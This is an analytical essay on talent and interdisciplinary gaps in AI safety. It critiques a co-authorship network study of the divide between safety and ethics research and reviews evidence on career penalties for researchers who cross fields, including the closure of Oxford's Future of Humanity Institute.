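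The requirement for commitment has a similar drawback. Employers have reason to want staff who won't leave for a better-paid job and who could later be promoted to set strategy. But some interview questions test whether a candidate has attended the right events and knows the community's vocabulary, and an experienced official who worries a great deal about AI could fail them. One applicant with more than 20 years in public health, much of it in government, had heard from several people that former government employees are too rule-bound for AI safety, even though public health workers often have to act quickly on poor information.

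### Organising the wrong work

One reader of the Kairos post objected that if specialists have a mistaken idea of what AI is, adding capable people will only speed up work based on that idea. The reader also thought organisers might be good at noticing such mistakes, because they see several specialties at once. This seems possible, but organisers are less likely to question their employer's view of the problem if they were hired for sharing it.

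A commenter on Kairos's later update worried more specifically that training programmes also supply AI companies with people who make AI more capable. Suppose 900 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and the programmes add 100 to each group. The ratio falls from 9:1 to 5:1, but doubling the number of safety researchers could still speed companies up if a lack of safety work is what stops them from moving faster.

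A university organiser who knows Kairos's programmes replied that even a one-for-one trade would probably be worthwhile because safety is so neglected, and that Kairos does much better than that. The disagreement is about what limits the pace of AI development, which can't be settled with hiring data.

### The first Generator Residency

In the summer of 2026, 27 people went to Berkeley for the first residency. It lasted three months and paid $6,000 a month plus housing. Residents designed their own projects or helped existing organisations. They included:

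- a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who were considering a move into AI safety
- Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have applied to or taken part in AI safety programmes
- work as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation
- training for researchers who had become managers without any preparation
- a weekend to introduce 40 leading competitive debaters to AI safety
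- software for interviewing AI models about their own welfare

More than half of the residents worked on recruiting, training or placing other people. That directly addresses the problem Kairos described, but it will take longer to judge whether the residency was useful, because that depends on what those other people go on to do. Talent Commons could reduce the reliance on referrals by letting employers find good applicants whom another programme turned down, but it won't help them find people who have never applied to one.

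Kairos calls the first cohort successful but gives no placement figures for it. It reports that about 80 participants across all its programmes, including a much larger one for researchers, later found full-time jobs in AI safety. Its goal for the residency was to place most of the residents who wanted jobs within 12 months, so the results can't be fairly judged until August 2027. Some of the projects continued after the summer. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two training programmes that came out of the residency, one a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

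The April figures may already be out of date, because organisations have started to respond to the shortage. MATS (2026), a research fellowship, added a track for founders and field-builders in the autumn. Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and grew from three people in January to 12.

Training people may not be enough if they don't stay. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, one resident describes seeing a fair amount of burnout in the field. Organisations also lose what departing organisers knew. A participant in the earlier interviews had joined a six-year-old organisation with no record of how it had made its decisions, so they had to ask a chain of former staff. A new programme manager there would spend months recovering what a few written procedures could have preserved.

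### What this says about researchers who cross disciplines

None of these figures shows whether AI safety has enough researchers who can work across disciplines. Suppose a think tank advertises two posts. For the first, managing its programmes, 400 people apply and 3 meet the requirements. For the second, studying who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, it gets 35 good lawyers, 24 good engineers and 1 person who knows both fields. If Kairos asked, the think tank would truthfully report a shortage of organisers and dozens of qualified researchers.

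The think tank may also lack cross-disciplinary researchers, depending on the work. It has only one candidate if the study needs a single person who understands both law and machine learning, but plenty of people if a lawyer and an engineer can do it together. The count of research fellows has the same limitation, since it combines technical and policy programmes without showing how many fellows could do both kinds of work.

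*Talent Constraints* reports a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. But the evidence is unpublished, and the author is less certain about policy hiring than about any other part of the review. To measure this shortage, someone would have to ask employers which jobs need both kinds of knowledge in one person and how many applicants have both.

The two shortages could still affect each other. An organiser who introduces a lawyer to an engineer makes it less important to find someone who is both. Organisers can also help specialists learn to work across fields. For example, two of the Generator residents designed an eight-day course in Washington to introduce 15 technical AI safety professionals to policy work.

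## How much AI safety depends on a few connecting researchers

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few people and could disappear if they left. Their data show a divide between the two communities, but provide much weaker evidence that only a few people connect them.

### From 102,329 papers to a network

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from their twelve conferences. Nine cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in safety or ethics. The two researchers drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Only 11,831 papers matched at least one keyword.

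The keywords caught most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones. In a test on 225 papers with known labels, the false positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to check from each title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic. Its labels matched those of each of two human annotators more than 90% of the time, and 6,442 papers remained after this filtering.

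Each paper then received a score:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". Each author gets a score in the same way, based on all their papers. The network excludes authors with only one paper, who would have made it too sparse to analyse. This reduced it from 20,690 authors to 4,564.

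| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

About half of the people in the network have a mixed record, which is surprising if safety and ethics are separate communities. Some of them probably do work on both. But the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "transparency", so a paper on biased hiring software could count as mixed because its abstract mentions testing.

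### Three measures on a small network

Suppose three safety researchers, Ana, Ben and Caro, have all written papers with one another. Three ethics researchers, Dev, Eli and Fay, have done the same. Caro and Dev have written one paper together, so the network has seven links.

*Homophily* is the share of links that join people from the same group. Here it is 6/7, or 86%. We can judge whether that is high by comparing it with a *null model*, a randomised version of the network. If we kept the links but assigned the three "safety" and three "ethics" labels at random, on average 40% of links would join people with the same label.

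*Bridge concentration* measures how much of the brokerage the best-connected people do. It is the share of the shortest paths between the groups that run through these people. Here, all nine paths run through Caro and Dev.

*Reachability* is the share of pairs who can reach each other within a given number of steps. Five of the nine cross-group pairs are within two steps of each other. The other four, such as Ana and Eli, need three. Members of the same group are all one step apart.

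### How separate the two groups are

Homophily in the real network was 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be quite right, because a joint paper counts towards both authors' scores. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper together, at least one of them ends up with a mixed record, so homophily among authors with unmixed records would always be 100%.

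Roytburg and Miller must therefore have counted authors with mixed records, presumably by assigning each to the side that their keywords favoured. Their other figures fit this explanation. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within the group. If there are only two groups, then for every 100 links between them there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which gives

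(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

In 83.1% of collaborations, the collaborators lean the same way, far more than the roughly 51% that random pairing would produce with groups of these sizes.

However, some of it comes from the method. Suppose we labelled every paper by tossing a coin, and two authors had three papers each, one of them joint. Each author leans towards the label that most of their papers have. Because they share a paper, they would lean the same way 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Roytburg and Miller's null model shuffles the authors' labels, which removes this effect from the baseline. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' scores would be a fairer test.

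The choice of null model can change a result. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, did not find the preference among men for male co-authors that some earlier studies had reported. It suggests that researchers may need to control for network structure to measure homophily correctly.

The results on reachability are less striking. After five steps, paths connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. But pairs of ethics researchers were even harder to connect:

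| Pairs connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher was more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than another ethics researcher. Part of the gap may therefore come from ethics researchers being less connected in general, perhaps because they work in smaller teams. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-group average was no longer statistically significant.

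What the papers discuss is better evidence of a divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, including preprints and work from AI safety laboratories. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and they checked 272 of the papers themselves. They classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field in any depth. Only 59 papers both engaged with it and combined the two fields' concerns.

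About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers at least mentioned the other field. Many of the rest had little reason to, since someone improving a technical method may not need to discuss fairness. The two fields also share research problems, such as how to learn what people value. Ideas can travel between people who never write together, and a co-authorship network would miss this.

### Whether a few people hold the groups together

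The main evidence that the links between AI safety and AI ethics are fragile is that most of them depend on a few researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, carried 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The top 5%, about 228 people, carried 88.1%. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of *papers*, but the table with these results is about authors.

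A network can be this concentrated without any divide. Suppose a professor has written separately with each of eight students, who have never written with one another. Whichever four students we label "safety", with the other four labeled "ethics", all 16 paths between the groups run through the professor, so the concentration is not evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

When Roytburg and Miller ran this kind of test by shuffling the labels, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% carried 86.4%. The divide between safety and ethics therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 58 percentage points for the top 1%, and less than 2 points for the top 5%. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

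In another null model, Roytburg and Miller rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of co-authors the same. The top 1% then carried 38.3%. Much of the concentration arises because some people have many more co-authors than others.

Depending on a few connecting researchers seems to be normal in science. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman studied networks of scientists who published between 1995 and 1999. In the physics network, an average of 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through one of that scientist's collaborators.

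Newman also notes that papers with many authors can make people look better connected than they are. A paper with 1,000 authors links almost 500,000 pairs, many of whom have probably never met. Newman proposes giving a link less weight when the paper has more authors. Roytburg and Miller weight links by how many papers two people share, but not by how many other authors those papers have. Some of their best-connected authors may rank highly only because they contributed to papers with many authors.

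Roytburg and Miller tested what would happen if the connectors left by removing the authors with the most co-authors and measuring the paths again. The table shows the share of paths that ran through the top 5% of authors.

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

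The fall was 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. It was therefore smaller in the real network than in either null model, although the paper describes it as much steeper.

They also report that after 100 removals, the share of paths between safety and ethics carried by the top 1% of researchers fell to zero, and conclude that the most central connections had vanished. But the share also fell to zero in both null models, most likely because all 46 or so researchers in the top 1% were among the 100 removed. Many paths must have remained, because the top 5% still carried 81.8% of them.

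The share of paths that run through certain people doesn't measure how badly the groups would be cut off without them. We would also need to know how many safety–ethics pairs lost their connection and how much longer the remaining paths became. The closest measure in the study is homophily, which rose from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 researchers were removed, and to 90.7% after 400, almost a tenth of the network. The groups therefore seem to separate gradually rather than suddenly as researchers are removed.

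### What happens when well-connected researchers really leave

Deleting someone from a dataset also means assuming that nobody replaces them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, tested this assumption with 21 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. They compared the networks of each scientist's collaborators in the five years before and five years after the death.

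Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between what happened to links among the former collaborators of eminent scientists who died and those of eminent scientists who lived. Links in the first group fell by 84%, which resembles the collapse that simulations predict, but fewer than 20% of collaborations in the life sciences last more than a year, so most of these links would have ended anyway. The collaborators had also found other co-authors, and their wider networks had grown.

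Roytburg and Miller combine six years of papers into one network. If collaborations in AI are as short as those in the life sciences, many of the links had already ended by 2025, and the network can't show how quickly new ones form.

Still, 21 deaths are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Also, life scientists who lose a collaborator can look for another in their own field, while a lawyer who loses the only machine-learning researcher she knows may struggle to find a replacement.

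Two other studies suggest that losing a partner with different knowledge can harm a researcher's work. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied the deaths of 63 eminent life scientists, using 9,263 pairs of a deceased scientist and a co-author. They measured the intellectual distance between the two by comparing the journals in which each published. Co-authors who had been very close to the scientist or very distant lost more output than those in the middle, but only the very close ones produced less high-quality work. A lawyer and an engineer would be a distant pair, so the study suggests that if one died, the other might publish less, but the quality of their work might not fall.

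The second study, *Filling the Gap*, looked at inventors in companies. Those who lost a collaborator outside the company later produced 8% fewer patents, and the drop was larger if the collaborator had complementary knowledge. Losing a colleague inside the company had almost no effect. If AI safety is similar, an AI company could probably cope with losing a lawyer on its own staff, but might suffer more from losing touch with one at a university.

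A job move can also create a connection. *What holds AI safety together?* found that most authors with several affiliations in its network of 200 papers had moved between sectors in mid-career. When a professor leaves for an AI company, her university may gain a contact there.

### Law, economics and philosophy

Even an accurate measure of the divide between safety and ethics would not show how well AI safety connects disciplines. Roytburg and Miller have no separate category for law, economics or philosophy. Their ethics keywords include "AI regulation", "copyright" and "economic displacement", so a lawyer and an economist who write about regulation could both count as ethics researchers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on contracts combined computer science with law and economics, but a similar paper that used only safety keywords would count as a collaboration within safety.

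The study covers only conference papers, so it also leaves out journals and company reports. Legal scholars mostly publish in journals, so the network probably misses many of them. Excluding preprints probably removes more safety work than ethics work, because ethics researchers have two large conferences of their own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no equivalent for safety, so they added papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because preprints have not been through peer review and often reappear later as conference papers.

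Many of the "safety" papers in their network may also have little to do with the AI safety community. The language model classified general work on reliability and harmful output as safety research, and many machine-learning researchers do such work without particular interest in catastrophic risk.

*What holds AI safety together?*, by contrast, mapped a network of AI safety's own best-known papers and found that more than 95% of the 1,815 authors in the network belonged to a single connected group. That fits the idea of a "space between fields" in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, but the sociologists hand-picked the papers from work that practitioners consider most important. One reader pointed out that researchers in the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as the whole sample. The sociologists plan to repeat the analysis with a larger sample.

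Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the effect of each field's mix of disciplines as an open question. Some disagreements between safety and ethics researchers might come from different ideas of what counts as evidence rather than different values. If so, introducing more researchers to one another might not resolve those disagreements.

### Roytburg and Miller's recommendations

Roytburg and Miller make three proposals for bringing safety and ethics closer together:

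- shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaking (attempts to get round its safeguards) and to treat different groups fairly
- conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides
- research that combines methods, for example by using interpretability tools to look for bias, or by involving affected people in deciding which values an AI system should follow

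The case for shared benchmarks doesn't depend on the network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, so a developer who tests only for toxicity could make a system less fair without noticing. They also found that none of the 59 papers bridging the two fields dealt with resistance to attacks, so a benchmark that combined jailbreaking with fairness would fill a gap.

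Requiring researchers from the two fields to write papers together is riskier. It would lower homophily, but some researchers might add a co-author from the other field just to qualify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that merging the communities may not be desirable, because separate groups can pursue different ideas without compromising. They would rather start with shared problems.

### How to measure dependence

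A better study would label people by their training rather than by the words in their abstracts. It would include law reviews, preprints and company reports, and build a separate network for each year. Researchers could then identify people who had connected two disciplines and see what happened after they left.

Suppose the lawyers and engineers around one connecting researcher write ten joint papers a year, four of them with her, and then she leaves the field. If the others still write ten a year, they have made up for her absence. If they write six, the field has lost only the papers she would have co-written. If they write two, some collaborations she wasn't part of also depended on her.

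The number of joint papers could also change for other reasons, such as a new source of funding, so researchers would need to compare groups that lost a connector with similar groups that kept theirs. They should also focus on departures unrelated to the work, such as a move for family reasons, because people may leave when a collaboration is already failing.

Publication records would still leave out organisers. To find them, researchers could ask co-authors how they met. If many co-authors named the same few organisers, the field could depend heavily on those people too.

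## Whether careers punish researchers who cross fields

People who connect fields may also leave because they can't build a career on that work. An academic has to publish, get hired, win grants and eventually get a permanent post, and the people who judge each step usually belong to one discipline. If a lawyer tests AI agents, law journal editors might consider her papers too technical, hiring committees might want someone to teach contracts, and nobody on the grant panel might be able to assess her experiments.

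Large studies of other sciences have measured penalties in publishing, hiring and funding for researchers who cross fields. The most relevant evidence on long-term jobs comes from one Oxford institute, which did early work on AI safety and closed in 2024. Many AI safety researchers now work outside universities, where different people make decisions about publishing, jobs and funding.

### Publishing

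Berkes and colleagues followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They scored how interdisciplinary each person's work was around the time of the doctorate, then recorded how long the person kept publishing. They counted a career as over after five years without a paper.

Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than those in the middle.

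Researchers who have held a temporary research post are considered for tenure, a permanent job, roughly eight years after their doctorate. Berkes and colleagues suggest that departments' tenure criteria push interdisciplinary researchers out. Their data can't confirm this, because people also stop publishing when they take a good job in industry.

The publication records come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A biologist who moved into computer science or law and published only there could seem to have stopped publishing. The most interdisciplinary researchers are probably the most likely to do this, so the gap between eight and 20 years may overstate how many careers really ended.

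Poor papers do not seem to explain the early exits. Berkes and colleagues called a paper a "flop" if it was in the least-cited quarter, with 11 citations or fewer. Among papers by the same researcher, the more interdisciplinary ones were less likely to flop.

Most of that advantage came from citing at least some work outside a paper's main discipline. Papers that cited none were about 18 percentage points more likely to flop. Extra breadth beyond that mattered so little that a paper taking 60% of its references from other disciplines was only about 1.7 points less likely to flop than one taking 20% (0.4 × 4.2). Some papers with no outside references may have been short pieces with few references at all, which might attract few citations for other reasons.

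A paper can also avoid failure without being important. The finding is compatible with the pivot penalty, which depends on how far researchers move from their own earlier work, not on how many disciplines they cite.

Researchers who began with above-average interdisciplinarity narrowed their work over their careers, especially in the first few years after graduating, while those who began below average broadened theirs. The broadening was larger, so researchers as a whole became more interdisciplinary with experience. Berkes and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for researchers who had left, and when they counted only papers on which the researcher was first or last author, which usually means they led the work.

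This suggests that a cautious researcher should become established in one field before branching out. Berkes and colleagues worry that such researchers are worse at interdisciplinary work than people who started with it, but the difference they found is tiny. Raising the share of outside references from 20% to 60% cut the risk of a flop by about 1.5 points for people who began in the more disciplinary half and 1.8 points for the others.

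Waiting has other drawbacks. A machine-learning student who waits until she has tenure to learn any law might start in the late 2030s, by which time courts will probably have settled many of the questions about AI agents. Early exits could also leave fewer people to train others. Doctoral students with interdisciplinary advisers tended to do more interdisciplinary work, even in papers written without the adviser, though some may have chosen their advisers because they already wanted to work that way.

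### Hiring

In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied where new academics get their first permanent-track job. Their sample has 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and joined one of 355 US universities.

They measured interdisciplinarity from the references in each person's doctoral-stage papers, using an index that allows for how different the disciplines are. If pᵢ is the share of a paper's references in discipline i, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between disciplines i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, then

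interdisciplinarity = 1 − Σ Sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where the sum covers every pair of disciplines, including each discipline paired with itself. Suppose half of a paper's references are to law and half to machine learning, and the similarity between the two is 0.1. The paper scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.025) = 0.45. If the two disciplines were close relatives with a similarity of 0.8, it would score only 0.1. A person's score is the median of their papers' scores. In most fields, the average new academic outside the top fifth of universities scored about 0.45.

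The main results concern posts at the top 5% of universities in each subfield:

| Broad field of the post | Change in the odds for each 0.1 rise in the score |
|---|---|
| Life and earth sciences | −13.1% |
| Biology and health | −12.4% |
| Physics and engineering | −11.2% |
| Social sciences | −10.5% |
| Mathematics and computing | no clear effect |

A 12% fall in the odds is smaller than it may sound. Someone with a 10% chance of a top post would have a chance of about 8.9% if their score were 0.1 higher, and about 7% if it were 0.3 higher. The effect was also weaker when Zheng and colleagues counted more universities as "top".

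They controlled for the rank of the university that awarded the doctorate, how many papers the person had published, how often others had cited them, and the adviser's output and seniority. So the gap does not arise simply because interdisciplinary students publish less or attend lower-ranked universities.

The penalty mainly affected people who took a job in the field of their doctorate. For people who moved to a different field, interdisciplinarity made little or no difference to their chance of a top post. In the social sciences and in life and earth sciences, it slightly raised the chance of moving to a top university in a distant field. People who had changed field were also more common among new staff at the top 10% of universities (27.4%) than in the whole sample (22.0%).

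A doctoral student in law who has also published on machine learning might therefore face the penalty if she applies to a leading law school, but not to a computer science department that wants somebody who understands regulation. Such departments may be rare, so she could still have fewer jobs to apply for.

The exception for mathematics and computing is only partial, so it offers limited reassurance for AI safety. Even in that field, interdisciplinary people with doctorates from leading universities were less likely to get a top post. The field was also the least interdisciplinary of the five, so the data are weaker evidence about people who combine computing with something as distant as ethics. Zheng and colleagues left out people with doctorates in the arts and humanities, so the data don't cover philosophers.

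Everyone in the sample got a faculty job. If interdisciplinary graduates are also less likely to get one, the real penalty is larger than these figures show. It could also be smaller, because some of them may have preferred a lower-ranked university with a research centre that suited them.

The penalty may affect women more than men. Women in the sample had an average interdisciplinarity score of 0.45 and men 0.41. If each 0.1 increase lowers the odds of a top post by 12%, that difference would lower a woman's odds by about 5%. But when Zheng and colleagues compared women and men with similar records and interdisciplinarity, women in life and earth sciences and in biology and health were more likely than men to get top posts.

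### Funding

Most studies of research grants include only the winners, so they can't show who was turned down. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) uses data on all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to Australia's main scheme for fundamental research. The scheme covers every discipline, including law and philosophy.

Applicants chose from 1,238 subject codes and said what percentage of the project belonged to each. The codes form a tree, much like the one biologists use to show how species are related. Bromham and colleagues borrowed a measure of biodiversity that gives a high score to a project split evenly between distant branches. A collaboration between biologists and artists therefore scores higher than one between biochemists and geneticists. If d is this score, from 0 for a single code to 1 for the greatest possible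 spread, their estimate of the chance of funding is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

This gives 20.5% for a single-field proposal and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary proposal possible. The pattern held in nearly every field and after accounting for the type of university and the number of lead researchers.

The long-run evidence is more encouraging. Berkes and colleagues note that interdisciplinary researchers eventually win more and larger grants than specialists. The evidence comes from British grants awarded between 2006 and 2018 by the country's seven research councils, each of which covers a different group of disciplines. It compares researchers funded by at least two councils with researchers funded by only one. Among 709 pairs with similar records up to 2010, the researchers funded by more than one council did better from 2011 to 2018.

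Both results can be true because the Australian figures describe proposals and the British ones describe people. A researcher can make up for a lower success rate by applying more often. Ten single-field proposals with a 20.5% chance each would win about 2.1 grants on average, while 16 of the most interdisciplinary kind would win about 2.4. Someone known to two research councils also has more places to apply. However, the extra applications take time. The British data also leave out rejected proposals, so they can't be used to work out how many proposals the successful researchers wrote.

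The two studies also define interdisciplinarity differently. In the British data, a scientist who wins one grant in biology and another in medicine counts as interdisciplinary, even when neither proposal combines fields. Such scientists could do well even if panels disliked every proposal that did.

The British comparison includes only people who had already won grants, and most of these schemes require applicants to hold a permanent post. It shows that broad researchers can thrive once they are established. A new graduate in AI safety who wants to combine law and machine learning is more like the Australian applicants, and will see any long-run benefit only if somebody funds the first project.

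### The Future of Humanity Institute

A university can create a centre where people from several disciplines work together, but it usually still depends on a department. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was part of the Faculty of Philosophy for all of its 19 years. FHI started with enough money for three years and had about 40 staff at its peak. Its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics and other subjects, and they helped to establish AI safety as an academic topic.

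According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg (2024), a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute from its early days, describes its hiring problems in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The institute found it almost impossible to appoint a senior person whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, so a senior computer scientist could hardly get a job there, even though AI had become one of its main subjects. The rules also made it hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background.

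FHI had enough money in its later years. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but much of it remained unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and then to the freeze. After both a funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails before FHI could use the money.

Oxford has said little in reply. In Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history based partly on interviews, the university says that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and decided to close FHI after such a review. It also acknowledges the institute's contribution to the field. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of capacity to manage FHI.

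The university had some reason to find FHI difficult. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without filling in risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay the bills for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. A senior staff member who resigned in 2021 criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In early 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. It cleared him that August and told him the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure.

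Some of the conflict came from differences between disciplines. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. By the end, FHI employed far more people from other subjects than philosophers. An excellent report on AI policy might have done nothing for the faculty's standing in philosophy.

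Sandberg accepts part of the blame, saying that FHI invested too little in its relationship with the faculty and several times misjudged how people elsewhere in the university would take its messages. He recommends finding friendly local "translators". FHI had connected philosophers with computer scientists and insurers, but it had no one to explain the institute to the philosophy faculty that housed it.

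A similar institute's success in the same faculty would help show how much the faculty's structure mattered. Ough, writing in November 2024, pointed to the Global Priorities Institute, which combined philosophy with economics and psychology, produced more conventional academic work, and had survived the same bureaucracy. The institute closed in July 2025, after seven years. Its announcement gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that the faculty pushed it out. But its earlier survival no longer shows that fitting in was enough for an institute to last there.

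FHI had never offered individual researchers much job security. Sandberg estimates that it offered contract extensions to only about 30% of the people it hired. This was deliberate, because universities can rarely dismiss anyone and short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people. A researcher could spend two or three years working across disciplines there and then have to apply to an ordinary department, with the disadvantages that Zheng and colleagues measured.

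Many former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) didn't go back to a university department. FHI's largest team left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Ough reports that other former staff work for AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Most of these careers continued after FHI closed, though its closure left one less place to do interdisciplinary research.

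### Jobs outside universities

AI companies have started to hire philosophers, who once had few job options outside universities. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names four at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote much of Claude's constitution. It also names several at Google DeepMind, including Adam Bales, who previously worked at the Global Priorities Institute. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of" philosophers.

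The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* says some jobs for philosophers at AI firms pay six-figure salaries. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it wrote the rules for ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably consulted most of them briefly rather than offering them careers.

AI companies probably hire few philosophers compared with other kinds of staff. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's advertised jobs within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Hiring a dozen philosophers would be a big change for philosophy, even if it barely changed the makeup of a company's staff.

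Critics quoted in The Week suspect companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. If that is the motive, the jobs may disappear when they stop bringing good publicity. A philosopher who helps write the text a company trains its models on probably has a safer job than one who mainly gives talks, because the company would have to find someone else to do the work.

These appointments don't show that companies want generalists, because a company that hires an ethics expert may want a specialist in a discipline it lacks. Similarly, in the study by Zheng and colleagues, breadth didn't help people who changed fields or hinder them much. Askell had published technical work on language models before writing the constitution, but one prominent example can't establish how much that experience usually counts.

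Universities have also become more interested in hiring philosophers who work on AI. In 2013 about 1% of the jobs on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy posts, mentioned AI or a related subject among the specialisms wanted, compared with about 16% in 2025. Studying machine learning is therefore less of a career risk for a philosopher now than it was in 2013. Departments may come to accept a combination of fields as a specialism of its own, which would help later researchers more than those who first combined the fields.

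Lawyers have found a different route, through non-profits. The Future of Humanity Institute's publication list includes a 2020 paper, led by Cullen O'Keefe, on how AI companies could share very large profits with everyone. O'Keefe later led the work on law-following AI, which came partly from the Institute for Law & AI. An organisation devoted to one combination of fields doesn't have to consider whether a candidate fits an older discipline.

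The best evidence for economists comes from a Global Priorities Institute training programme, which took on young economists before their doctorates. The institute lists 14 subsequent placements at 12 institutions, including MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. These excellent results suggest that an early period at an interdisciplinary institute need not harm an academic career. However, the fellows had stayed within economics, and the institute does not say how many people took part.

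FHI's own programme was more ambitious. In 2018 the institute began giving promising young researchers two years to explore, because job applicants had often seemed too focused on narrow topics. The hiring freeze stopped it from taking new researchers. Sandberg says that junior researchers who left went on to "great things", but institutes naturally emphasise the successes when describing their own alumni.

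Fellowships that are still running could provide better evidence. PIBBSS, for example, brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. It could follow the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected, and compare their jobs after three and six years. The two groups would be similar at the start, so a later difference would probably be due to the fellowship. A list of where fellows ended up can't show whether the programme helped them or selected people who would have done as well without it.

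Researchers who leave the university also rely on different gatekeepers. Many AI safety groups depend on a few large funders, so a researcher could lose her job because a single funder changed its priorities. FHI's researchers had a funder who wanted to support them, but their faculty did not want to employ more of them. At an independent group, the funder's support would have been enough, but they would have had no university salary to fall back on if that support ended.

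Researchers who leave academia may find it hard to return. Someone who spends five years writing confidential safety assessments for a company or a government will have few papers to show a hiring committee. The data on biomedical careers would show only that she had stopped publishing.

### Prejudice or a fair price

The penalties in hiring and funding could come from prejudice, with judges marking work down because it crosses fields, even when it is as good as the alternatives. They could also be fair because the work is weaker. Someone who divides her time between two fields knows less about each, and a team from several disciplines has to spend part of its grant learning to communicate. A funder should change its reviewers if they are prejudiced, but if the proposals are weaker, it should perhaps give applicants more time and training.

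Bromham and colleagues leave both explanations open for the Australian grants. Reviewers from one discipline may be unable to judge a whole proposal, or proposals that combine fields may be less focused. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, favours the first. Reviewers may know each discipline in a project and still be poor judges of the plan for integrating them. A panel with one lawyer and one engineer would have this problem if neither had worked with the other's profession.

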